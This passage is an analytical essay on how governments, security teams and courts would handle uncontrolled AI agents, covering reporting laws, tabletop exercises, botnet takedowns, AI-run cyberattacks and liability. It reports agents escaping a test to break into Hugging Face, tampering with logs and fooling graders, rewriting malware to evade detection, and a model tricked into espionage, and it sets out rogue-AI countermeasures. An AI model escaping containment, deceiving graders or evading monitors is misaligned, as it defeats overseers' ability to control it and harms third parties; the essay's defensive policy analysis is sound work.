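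California's AI safety law, SB 53, faced its first real case within seven months, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The state said that the attack fell below the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". Loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but an analysis by the California State Assembly describes such risks as ones that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to the National Law Review, developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around safety controls. OpenAI's agents had tried to tamper with logs and fool the automatic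 graders, but this was evidently not enough to require a report.

A high reporting threshold spares officials a report of every misbehaving chatbot, which they would soon stop reading. But it also means that they learn about an uncontrolled agent only after somebody has been hurt.

A lower threshold would not have solved the problem by itself, because a developer's deadline starts when it discovers an incident, and staff will not report an incident they do not recognize. OpenAI's on-call staff traced the agents' activity on 27 June and let the test continue. If the law had covered that activity and the 15 days had started then, the report would have been due on 12 July, a day after the agents got into Hugging Face. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, it would have been due on 30 June, which might have left time to act.

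The report might not have reached Hugging Face in any case, because California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, must restrict those about a developer's internal use of its models to staff who need to know, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. The office will publish anonymised summaries once a year, starting in 2027, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). After the law's first year, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) still listed getting enough information about serious incidents among California's unfinished tasks. OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. The state has also sued OpenAI over the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*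 (2026).

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI emergencies, prematurely counts New York among the places that require reports. A New York report will have to state the incident's date, why it qualifies, what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It is useful to ask about internal use because the July agents escaped from a test inside OpenAI. Illinois has also enacted a law with incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

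The United States has no nationwide equivalent. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill that would require incident reports, but by mid-September 2026 neither that bill nor the ten other AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor.

The European wording fits the July attack better than California's, because the attack was plainly a serious cybersecurity breach and injured nobody. A report under the European code is also not an admission of wrongdoing, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so developers have one less reason to keep quiet.

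### Emergency plans

The Future Society finds that the United States has no federal plan for what to do when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. A state office could receive a perfect report within 24 hours and still have no procedure to follow.

China's written plans go further. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services, which sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity and set out what to do for prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues think this is a good foundation but judge that Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that measures against catastrophic risks remain underdeveloped. The guidelines also rely on the provider of an AI service to monitor it and act, which would help less if the provider had gone bankrupt or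 lost track of an agent.

The broadest comparison of countries is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by a writing group from Chinese institutions with a co-lead at the University of Cambridge. The group used public documents up to 31 August 2026 to grade 24 countries on 22 indicators as S (the best), A, B, C or D. It counts S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". Sixteen countries earned an S or A for monitoring AI risks, about ten for responding to incidents, seven for sharing warnings across borders and holding joint exercises, and six for reporting incidents.

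To get an A for incident response, a country needs three things:

- an emergency plan that covers AI
- coordination between agencies, a review after an incident, or records of how systems recovered
- an exercise with an AI scenario, or a real AI incident that it has handled since 2024.

A country can therefore earn an A without holding an exercise. The World Internet Conference also defines an AI incident broadly, as an event in which an AI system's use or failure leads to injury, disruption, property loss or a breach of rights. Handling a deepfake fraud could count, although it is little evidence of how the country would deal with an agent nobody controls. The count of ten countries probably overstates readiness for novel AI agents.

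The grades could also be too low, because the researchers ignored general cybersecurity reporting rules and channels unless they mentioned AI, and recorded a "no" wherever they found no public evidence. If ordinary security measures generally work as well as they did at Hugging Face, a country with a good cyber emergency plan may be better prepared than its grade indicates.

Another weakness of the reporting criteria is that the legal duty needn't cover near misses. An A requires only that duty, an official channel and a real case. The unplanned message board that OpenAI's staff saw in May was a near miss, and reporting it would have given outsiders more than six weeks' notice.

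### The Robot Insurgency exercise

A plan may still fail when people try to use it, and exercises can reveal this with little effort. The best-documented exercise on uncontrolled agents comes from the research organisation RAND. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario, which they held over two months from spring 2025. The format takes two hours, needs no preparation and suits 10 to 16 participants, who play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser.

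In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, participants learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents with no known motive. The agents have spread through the world's digital systems and begun to take over factories.

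RAND's team did not count whom participants suspected first. But in all four runs participants discussed who the most likely attacker was, and China is the only suspect that appears in the heading of this part of the findings. What participants wanted to do depended on the answer:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
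| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired partner |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agent spreading | Necessary partner |

Participants considered these responses incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. This is a serious problem for the view that defenders don't need a category for AI agents. Hugging Face did not need to know whose agents it was removing, because it controlled the machines they were on. But a government facing a worldwide attack depends on other governments, and a wrong guess about the attacker could turn the partner it needs most into an opponent. A military response to China would be the most dangerous kind of level 2 failure.

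Participants suggested some measures that would make sense whoever was responsible: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. A government that took these steps first could put off deciding who was to blame. However, participants said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them toward more aggressive action, so they might not have waited.

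Participants also doubted that the government could carry out even the sensible measures. In every run they wanted to shut down infected systems, but thought the United States had little ability to do it. They did not know which infrastructure to unplug first, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Many of the machines belonged to private companies, some of them abroad.

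In the second turn, the attacker was no longer in doubt, and participants in all four runs wanted to counterattack but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area and could easily be an over-response in a country that depends on electronics. Some participants wanted to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that this would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

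Participants also wanted to understand the agents' motives and psychology so they could communicate with them. This could be useful, but it is a habit from dealing with human enemies, and nothing in the scenario suggests that the agents would negotiate.

Participants agreed that, whoever was behind the attack, they would need a detailed plan, including ways to find, track and shut down compromised systems. They said the United States had neither thought through such a plan nor built the means to carry it out. Many added that an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue agent had already spread as far as it had in the scenario.

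### Exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France

In 2026 RAND's European branch ran a related exercise with AISI and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe its three sessions, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor let anyone download an equally capable model with few safeguards, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer was no longer enough.

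The officials had no agreed threshold for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis, and they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They had no assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was, so they could not decide what to protect first. They depended on the developer for information about the model's risks. Because the state had funded the developer, acting against it meant admitting a mistake.

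The attackers in this scenario were human criminals, so the exercises did not test how officials would react to a novel AI agent. But they show that officials can lose time even against a familiar kind of attacker, which weakens any claim that officials in the American exercise were confused because the enemy was strange. A missing threshold delays the response to both criminals and AI agents, and is better described as poor preparation than as naivety.

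Still, governments would probably depend on the developer even more if an agent were uncontrolled, because the developer may hold the only records of how it escaped, as OpenAI did in July 2026.

### What the exercises can prove

RAND designed its exercises to collect ideas, and they serve that purpose well. As tests of how institutions would perform, they have several flaws.

Most importantly, participants knew they were in an exercise about AI. The American series is called Day After AGI, and the team chose many participants for their work on AI policy. In the first turn's scenario, the government also considers military action against "implicated state actors" and shutdowns to contain AI agents. The briefing may therefore have prompted participants to think of both China and AI. An official who gets an alert on an ordinary weekend has no such hint, so the exercise probably overstates how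 readily officials would recognise an agent. It also cannot show how long recognition would take, because participants learned the answer in the second turn.

There was also no control group facing the same damage from human hackers, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difficulty came from the agents. The European sessions are the closest comparison, but they involved different countries and a different scenario, and the published findings do not include response times.

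Only 17 of the 50 people who took part in the American exercise were current or former officials, by Smith and colleagues' count, and 11 of those 17 were in a single run. In another run, nine of the 12 participants were junior analysts. The judgement that the country has no adequate plan therefore comes partly from people who would not know about a secret plan. But the judgement agrees with The Future Society's finding, and the former officials included deputy secretaries from several administrations.

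The exercise could also make officials look worse than they are, because a real committee would have its own staff and agencies, and more than two hours. RAND plans further runs in which participants may get ready-made plans or a fast way to identify the attacker. Comparing those runs with the first four could show whether preparation helps, provided the groups are otherwise similar.

### Proposals for loss-of-control planning

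*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from another RAND team, recommends that plans cover detection, escalation and containment. For detection, governments and developers would agree on a definition of loss of control and its signs, and share information, including who is using large amounts of computing power. For escalation, developers would write down who must be told what and when, and rehearse this regularly. Governments would consider compulsory reporting and protect employees who raise concerns. For containment, developers would prepare measures they can quickly apply and adapt.

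The three depend on one another, because containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. Somani and colleagues think firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough.

They also warned in July 2025 that there were no clear thresholds for when loss of control should trigger an emergency response. A year later, OpenAI still had no such threshold for its own tests.

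Apollo Research starts from the degree of harm. It reviewed 130 works, extracted 12 scenarios of loss of control and arranged them by how severe the harm would be and how hard it would be to stop. This gave three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, but less than the economic damage at which the US government treats an event as a national one.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, though not impossible.
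- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and ends in human extinction.

The degrees are meant to keep governments from overreacting to small failures or preparing too little for large ones. That aim is sensible, but the degrees describe how an incident ends, and responders have to act near the beginning. The attack on Hugging Face would presumably count as a deviation, but nobody could have known on the first day whether it would stay one. An emergency plan therefore also needs triggers that people can observe early, such as an agent reaching a network it was supposed to be cut off from, or using a password nobody gave it.

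Apollo Research's other proposal avoids this difficulty because it places limits on an agent before anything goes wrong. It covers the setting in which the agent works, the tools it has and the permissions that govern their use. The hypothetical defence ministry whose agent reroutes military supplies would first ask what else would fail if deliveries went wrong, because the setting is high-stakes. It would then ask whether the agent needs to change orders itself or could just recommend changes. If the agent does need to change orders, the ministry could require an officer to approve any change that affects a unit at the front.

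None of this requires the ministry to predict the agent's capabilities or goals, so the approach should work even for institutions that would fail to recognise a dangerous agent. However, it is vulnerable to commercial and military pressure. Apollo Research expects organisations to give AI systems more tools and wider permissions as they improve, until a single malfunction could cause a bounded or strict loss of control. It recommends delaying that situation and having emergency plans that are easy to carry out if it arises. The two proposals complement each other because limits reduce the number of emergencies and rehearsed escalation deals with those that still happen.

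### A fair test of readiness

A better exercise would hide the cause of the damage from the teams. Organisers would invite teams to a general crisis exercise without mentioning AI, then assign them at random to one of three versions. The damage would come from an uncontrolled AI agent in the first, human hackers of similar skill in the second, and a software fault in the third. The early damage would look the same in all three. Teams would get raw alerts and logs instead of an expert briefing, and would have to use the contacts, powers and plans they really have.

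Observers would record whom each team suspected first, when it raised the alarm, when it first cut off the attacker's access, money or computing power, and what harm its own measures caused. As in the squirrel experiment, the difference between the first two versions would be the evidence of naivety. The version with the software fault is necessary because a team that blames every breakdown on a rogue agent would do well in the first version for the wrong reason.

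The main obstacle to such an experiment is the number of teams it would need. If 80% of teams would contain the hackers within a day but only 50% would contain the agent, the experiment would need about 40 teams facing each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. RAND's American exercise had four teams in all. Nobody could recruit enough cabinet members for 80 teams. It would be easier to recruit the people on duty at companies, hosting firms and government agencies, who are also more likely to receive the first alert.

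## What experience with malware, botnets and fraud carries over

Participants in RAND's American exercise wanted to shut down infected systems but doubted that the government could. Computer-security teams have done this on a smaller scale since 1988, against software that spreads by itself, crosses borders and keeps running after its author has lost control of it. Institutions therefore have some experience with attackers that are not people. How useful that experience is against an AI agent depends on whether the old defences stopped the software or the person using it.

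### Worms and botnets since 1988

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help. A botnet is a network of infected computers that someone controls remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. A takedown is an operation to break up a botnet, for example by cutting the controller off from the infected computers or seizing the servers that send the commands.

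The Morris worm appeared on 2 November 1988. According to GAO (1989), the US Congress's auditing office, it exploited two software flaws and weak passwords, and within hours it had reportedly infected up to 6,000 of the internet's roughly 60,000 computers. Staff noticed quickly because copies of the worm clogged their machines. University experts cleared most sites in two days, although nobody was in charge of security for the whole network. Many sites disconnected themselves to stop the infection and then could not receive the fixes, so people passed some on by telephone or carried them by hand on tapes, as Make Tech Easier recounts. Before the end of the month, the Pentagon's research agency had commissioned the first computer emergency response team, at Carnegie Mellon University.

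A friend of the worm's author told reporters that its release was an accident. If so, the worm resembled a novel AI agent in that nobody ordered the harm. But the worm could not change its methods, so what experts learned from one copy applied to all of them.

Conficker was harder to beat because its author kept improving it. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, dates Conficker's release to 21 November 2008, four weeks after Microsoft patched the flaw it used. One security firm estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. Each infected computer used a formula to generate 250 web addresses a day and contacted them for new instructions. Software companies, researchers and the bodies that manage internet addresses formed a working group, which registered or blocked the addresses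 before the author could use them.

In February 2009 Conficker's author released a version that would generate 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April. The group had less than three weeks to arrange for more than 100 countries to block them, and it largely succeeded. The blocking kept the author from taking control of the botnet but could not clean the infected computers. About a million still had Conficker seven years later, according to CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete*.

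In 2016 the Mirai botnet took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and similar devices by trying factory-set passwords, and its controllers used them to flood websites with traffic. Investigators identified the three men responsible, who pleaded guilty in 2017. The men had already published the code, though, and other people kept using it to build botnets.

### AI-run attacks with people behind them

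AI agents have since done most of the work in several real attacks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against about 30 companies and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. The group persuaded Claude that it was helping a security firm test its clients' defences. Claude then did 80–90% of the tactical work, including finding weaknesses, writing attack code, trying stolen passwords and sorting stolen data by value. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes.

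Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 because the activity was so sustained. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts and warned victims. It could do this because the attackers were using its commercial model, which let it monitor their activity.

The second case is ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's data so that criminals can demand payment for the key. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes an attack that Clark's employer, the security company Sysdig, considers the first ransomware attack that an AI agent ran from start to finish. In June 2026 the agent entered one server through a known flaw, moved on to a company's database server and encrypted 1,342 configuration records. It used more than 600 separate pieces of code. When a login failed, it found and fixed the cause within 31 seconds.

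Sysdig captured the agent's code on the first server. The code was full of comments explaining why each step was worthwhile, which people rarely write in throwaway commands. The agent also acted on text that somebody had planted for it to read. This suggests that the server was a decoy, although Clark does not say so. If it was, we can learn little from the detection about whether an ordinary company would have noticed the agent.

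Clark told CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* that a person was behind this attack too, and had chosen the victim and set up the attack servers. But the agent may have worked against that person's interests. It displayed the encryption key once and never saved it, so a company that treated this as ordinary extortion and paid could not have recovered its data.

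In both cases the AI was a tool, so neither is a first encounter with a novel AI agent, but they show which defences an agent can already get past while a person is still directing it.

### What each defence relies on

| Defence | What it relies on | Against an agent with no human operator |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | The attacker reuses known code | Weak, because the agent can rewrite its tools |
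| Anomaly detection | The attack differs from normal activity | Useful until the agent learns to blend in |
| Patching | The attacker needs a flaw | Useful, one flaw at a time |
| Cutting command channels | Infected computers wait for orders | Useless, unless the agent depends on a remote AI model |
| Seizing servers | The attacker needs particular machines | Useful if defenders find every copy |
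| Freezing payments | The attacker receives or spends money | Useful only if the agent pays for what it uses |
| Tracing the operator | A person gives the orders | Leads to an owner or developer at best |

Signatures, which are descriptions of known malicious code, worked well when attackers needed time to rewrite their tools. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then altered and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. Defenders who rely on signatures alone would fail at level 3, because the attacker adapts faster than they can. Signatures still have some value, since the Chinese group's agents mostly used hacking tools that anyone can download and defenders already know.

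Anomaly detection can catch new kinds of attack, but *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* warns that agents can work through a system's ordinary functions, as a logged-in user would. Clark hopes defenders can exploit the explanatory comments agents tend to leave in their code, but an agent trying to hide could omit them. Its need for computing power would be harder to hide, and Bollinger and colleagues suggest looking for odd bills and unusual purchases of computing capacity.

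Patching carries over best, because neither people nor programs can use a flaw once it is fixed. The ransomware agent attacked the database server partly through a flaw from 2021 and a default security key that had been public since 2020. Clark expects agents to try all the old flaws, since doing so takes them almost no effort. Owners who put off patching because they thought nobody would bother to attack them are therefore less safe than before. But patching is not enough against an agent that then looks for another flaw, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

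The Conficker group's great success was cutting the malware's command channel, but that would achieve little against an agent that makes its own decisions. Even Conficker's author was finding a way around it. *Conficker Summary and Review*, from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, records that the 2009 version began to use direct connections between infected computers. Many AI agents do have a similar weakness, because they run on a model hosted by a company that can close their account, but the company has to notice the misuse first. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals spent about three weeks using an access key stolen from a victim.

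Every agent needs hardware, so seizing servers should still work. The difficulty is removing every copy. In a typical botnet, a few servers control thousands of computers, which are much less dangerous without them. That is why a million leftover copies of Conficker were tolerable. But a leftover copy of an AI agent might be able to plan and restart the attack by itself. Suppose an agent has 1,000 copies and a takedown removes 99% of them. If the ten survivors double every day, there will be 1,000 again within a week.

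Freezing payments hurts criminals because they have to turn an attack into money. An agent with no operator may not want a ransom, but it may need to pay for servers, so its bank could still stop it by blocking its payments. This fails if the agent runs on stolen accounts. Tracing payments can also mislead investigators. The Bitcoin address in the ransomware agent's note is a standard example in Bitcoin's documentation, and the agent may have copied it from its training data. The address also works, so Clark cannot tell whether it belongs to the attacker or a stranger.

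Microsoft offered $250,000 in the hunt for Conficker's author. iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures* lists the failure to attribute the worm to anyone among the effort's key shortcomings. The working group contained the worm anyway, which is encouraging for defenders who may face an AI agent with no culprit behind it. A search could still be worthwhile if it leads to a developer who can switch the agent off, as long as defenders do not wait for the result.

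### What banks know about fraud

Banks also have long experience of automated attacks, and their defences depend heavily on patterns of human behaviour. A typical fraud model compares each payment with the customer's earlier ones, and may consider the amount, the recipient, the time of day, the device and how the customer types. The bank trains the model on past payments that turned out to be honest or fraudulent, so the model is good at spotting a change, such as a pensioner's account sending money abroad at 3 a.m. from a new phone.

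Criminals can use AI to make fraud harder to notice. An Anthropic report describes a French-speaking criminal who used Claude to help develop an online shop for stolen payment cards. The shop gave buyers the cardholders' personal details and a map of their addresses, which could help a thief choose purchases that look local. The report also describes a network of fake dating apps built to defraud users. People still collect the money in these schemes, so banks know this kind of offender well.

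A novel AI agent could be harder to detect if it has run an account from the beginning, because its payments will match the account's history. The agent in the earlier example, which goes on selling data after its owner's company has failed, makes the same rent payments after the bankruptcy as before. A model that looks for changes in the payments would find none, even though the most important fact about the account has changed, which is that nobody is responsible for it any more.

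Harmless agents cause the opposite problem, because their activity can look like fraud. An AI agent shopping for a customer may make ten purchases in a minute, at any hour, from shops the customer has never used. The bank can block these payments and annoy honest customers, or retrain its model to accept them and lose some of the signs it used to detect thieves.

Banks' experience with scams in which customers send the money themselves may be more useful. The customer, password and device are all genuine, so the bank has to look at the receiving account as well. An account that is a week old, takes money from many strangers and passes it on at once is suspicious whether a person or an AI agent runs it. This test could expose an agent that collects stolen money, but not one that earns its income from ordinary customers and spends it on servers.

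### Last resorts against a worldwide agent

All these defences depend on the attack being small enough for defenders to deal with machine by machine. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures that the United States could in theory carry out alone, quickly and with global reach if a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe.

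The most destructive option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the Earth and destroy electronics with the resulting electromagnetic pulse. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Society could lose electricity, telecommunications and much of its computing. The AI might lose less, since a windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold and data centres may have good shielding. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

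A second option is to shut down the internet, which would disrupt payments, emergency services, traffic control and industrial plants. One way is to disable the 13 root servers of the domain name system, which translates names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Nine of the 12 organisations that run them are based in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail after a day, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Another way is to make the largest network operators withdraw the routes that carry traffic, but most of those operators are probably outside the United States. A third way is to cut the physical connections, which include more than 1,000 exchange points, undersea cables, satellites and private networks.

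Even if shutting down the internet contained the AI, people would still have to remove it without being online. Sites that disconnected in 1988 because of the Morris worm, a far simpler program, had the same problem.

The third option is to use other AI against the rogue AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", which would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs, and a hunter-killer AI, which would find and delete it. A hunter-killer could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to run on whatever machines it could find. If these tools worked as intended, they would damage society less than a pulse or a shutdown, but their makers could lose control of them too. Vermeer thinks they are more likely to work than the other two options, though still highly speculative.

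Vermeer thinks none of the three is reliable, so he puts prevention first and urges governments to agree on joint plans before a crisis. He deliberately left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he thinks would probably be better when defenders know where the AI is running.

### Where past success misleads

Some organisations have avoided serious cyberattacks because skilled attackers were scarce, rather than because their defences were strong. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that a shortage of human experts has been the main limit on the strategic effects of cyberattacks, and that AI agents will ease it. A small firm that has never had a serious break-in may have good security, or may never have been worth an expert's time. Its record looks the same in both cases, but only good security will protect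 it from an agent that can attack thousands of firms without needing an expert's time for each one.

Experience can also mislead defenders about which attackers are dangerous. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking and gave each a risk score from 0 to 100. An attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score. The Chinese espionage group scored 100, yet it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers. It stood out because it had built software around Claude that let the model link one step to the next without waiting for a person.

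All 13,873 actions in the study fitted a category in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, but no category covered an AI system that runs the whole sequence. MITRE's entry on the espionage campaign describes human operators using AI agents. That is accurate for this campaign, but an analyst who used it as the model for the next one would look for human operators even if there were none. The familiar steps are still good places to stop an attack, but they are a poor guide to how quickly the next step will come or whether removing a person would end the attack.

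Some of the most useful experience concerns organisation rather than technology. The Conficker group brought rival companies together without an official sponsor, but it relied on volunteers and personal contacts, even to alert the US government. Its members later recommended an official warning channel, a small paid staff and a plan for a long effort. According to the Rendon Group, they also regretted not concentrating on cleaning infected computers from the start. The Conficker infections left behind were a nuisance, but leaving an agent that can act alone on infected computers could undo the whole takedown.

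## Legal deterrence built for human offenders

Computer-security teams stop attackers by taking away their access. Criminal law also tries to prevent attacks by making people afraid to attempt them. This depends on offenders having something to lose and on courts being able to judge their intentions, but a novel AI agent may meet neither condition.

### When a threat outweighs the gain

The economist Gary Becker published the standard model of deterrence in 1968 (reprinted as *Crime and Punishment*, Becker, 1974). He assumes that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. The model explains crime by differences in people's costs and benefits, without assuming that criminals have unusual minds. Let *Y* be the gain from the offence, *p* the probability of conviction and *f* the punishment, converted into money. For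 someone indifferent to risk, the offence is worth *Y* − *pf*, so the threat deters when *pf* is greater than *Y*.

Suppose an employee could make $50,000 by breaking into a customer's database. Her chance of conviction is 0.2, and the fine, prison term and lost career would cost her the equivalent of $500,000. The expected penalty is 0.2 × $500,000 = $100,000, which is twice the gain, so she leaves the database alone. The penalty would no longer deter her if her chance of conviction fell below 0.1 or the penalty fell below $250,000.

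Now suppose an AI agent has the same opportunity but loses nothing if a court convicts it. The expected penalty is 0.2 × $0 = $0, and it would still be zero if the police caught every such agent. Becker measures the cost of prison by the earnings prisoners give up and the value they place on lost freedom and consumption. An agent without wages or a private life would lose little by either measure.

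Generous and colleagues make a similar argument about national security. Deterrence requires an adversary that perceives a threat, weighs the consequences and changes its behaviour. They think economic sanctions, legal liability and even military force may fail against an uncontrolled AI that can copy itself and secure its own computing power. They also warn that AI could make attacks harder to trace, which would reduce *p* for human attackers too. They offer reasoning rather than evidence, and acknowledge that such an AI may be unlikely in the near term.

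Shutdown can be a penalty for an AI agent because it stops the agent from finishing its task. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, accept this but still conclude that legal penalties would add no deterrence. They argue that companies routinely replace software that serves them poorly, so a capable AI whose goals differ from its owner's already expects to be shut down, and a court cannot threaten it with anything worse.

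The threat of shutdown therefore deters an agent only to the extent that offending makes shutdown more likely. Suppose an agent values staying in operation at the equivalent of $500,000. If a break-in raises its chance of shutdown from 10% to 30%, its expected loss is $100,000, the same as for the employee. If the owner will replace the agent next month whatever it does, the threat gives it no reason to hold back. Deterrence could work on an agent that plans ahead and expects its owner to leave it running if it behaves.

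Punishment can also prevent crime without frightening anybody. Becker points out that offenders cannot commit the same crimes while in prison, and shutting down an agent has a similar effect. But this works only after someone has caught the agent, so it cannot prevent the first offence.

### An intrusion nobody intended

Bruce Schneier asked why nobody had prosecuted OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face. One reason is that serious crimes usually require a guilty mind, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises the offence as obtaining information by intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation, or beyond what the authorisation allows.

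According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), a person who knowingly used an unknown flaw to enter another organisation's systems would clearly be committing a crime. The agents at Hugging Face had no authorisation either, but it is harder to identify a person who intentionally accessed the computers. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) raised this problem in relation to OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 August 2026.

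The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on a related question the next day. Amazon had told the AI company Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to use Amazon's online shop, and a lower court had ordered Perplexity to keep its shopping assistant out. The appeals court lifted the order. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and that the judges read "whoever" as a person. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), they held that the person who had accessed Amazon's computers was the customer who sent the assistant shopping. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no other federal appeals court had considered how the CFAA applies to AI agents.

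The court's reasoning works if there is a customer, but nobody sent OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face. The nearest equivalent to a customer is the staff who started the test, and they meant the agents to attack a closed environment. Prosecutors could argue that OpenAI was careless, since its staff had seen agents reach the internet weeks earlier, but carelessness does not amount to intentional access. Therefore, no one may be criminally liable for an intrusion that could send a human hacker to prison.

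Other courts could still decide differently, because the Ninth Circuit found only that Amazon was unlikely to win, and the dispute was about shopping rather than theft. The CFAA also lets victims sue for damages, but that may not help them much, because Amazon's case was itself a civil claim and the same word was an obstacle to it.

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that a court could, in principle, look for intention in the agent instead. Judges and juries cannot observe a human defendant's thoughts either, so they infer them from conduct and circumstances. For an AI system, they could look at the information it received, its instructions and its written reasoning. Under this test, the Anthropic model that wrote that its target appeared to be real would count as knowing what it was doing. A defence of honest mistake might apply to Mythos 5, which persuaded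 itself that it was in a simulation. The method looks usable, but legislators would first have to make the law apply to AI systems.

### Liability for owners and developers

*The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Hallevy, 2010) proposes three models of liability. A court could treat the AI as an instrument of the person behind it, hold people responsible for the natural and probable consequences of what they built or used, or convict the AI itself. The first model does not fit a novel agent, because nobody ordered the harm. The second depends on what people could have foreseen.

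Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a program that buys class materials for new Harvard students. It learns from online discussions of engineering projects to order radioactive material, and students die. If the programmers and the university took reasonable care and could not have foreseen this, none of them has committed a crime. Abbott and Sarch call such a case a "Hard AI Crime". They reject the remedy of criminalising any system that could foreseeably cause some kind of harm, because it would have made most early developers of the internet guilty.

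But experience changes what people can foresee. After July 2026, a developer can hardly claim that nobody had thought agents might leave a hacking test and attack strangers. The gap should therefore be widest when each kind of harm first occurs and shrink afterwards.

Victims can also sue for damages, often without having to prove that the defendant had a guilty mind. This makes developers more careful only if victims can find out whose agent harmed them. Suppose an escaped agent would do $10 million of damage, and a developer can spend $200,000 a year on precautions that reduce the annual chance of an escape from 5% to 1%. The precautions are worthwhile for society because they prevent $400,000 of expected damage a year. But the developer pays for the damage only if someone traces the agent back to it.

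| Developer's expected annual cost | Victims trace 30% of agents | Victims trace 80% of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Without precautions | $150,000 | $400,000 |
| With precautions, including their price | $230,000 | $280,000 |
| Cheaper choice | No precautions | Precautions |

The developer's choice changes when victims can trace half of the agents, so better records of which agent did what could prevent escapes even if the damages and the agents stayed the same. Such records are still scarce, and according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), no technical system yet attributes agents' actions and divides liability between organisations in real time.

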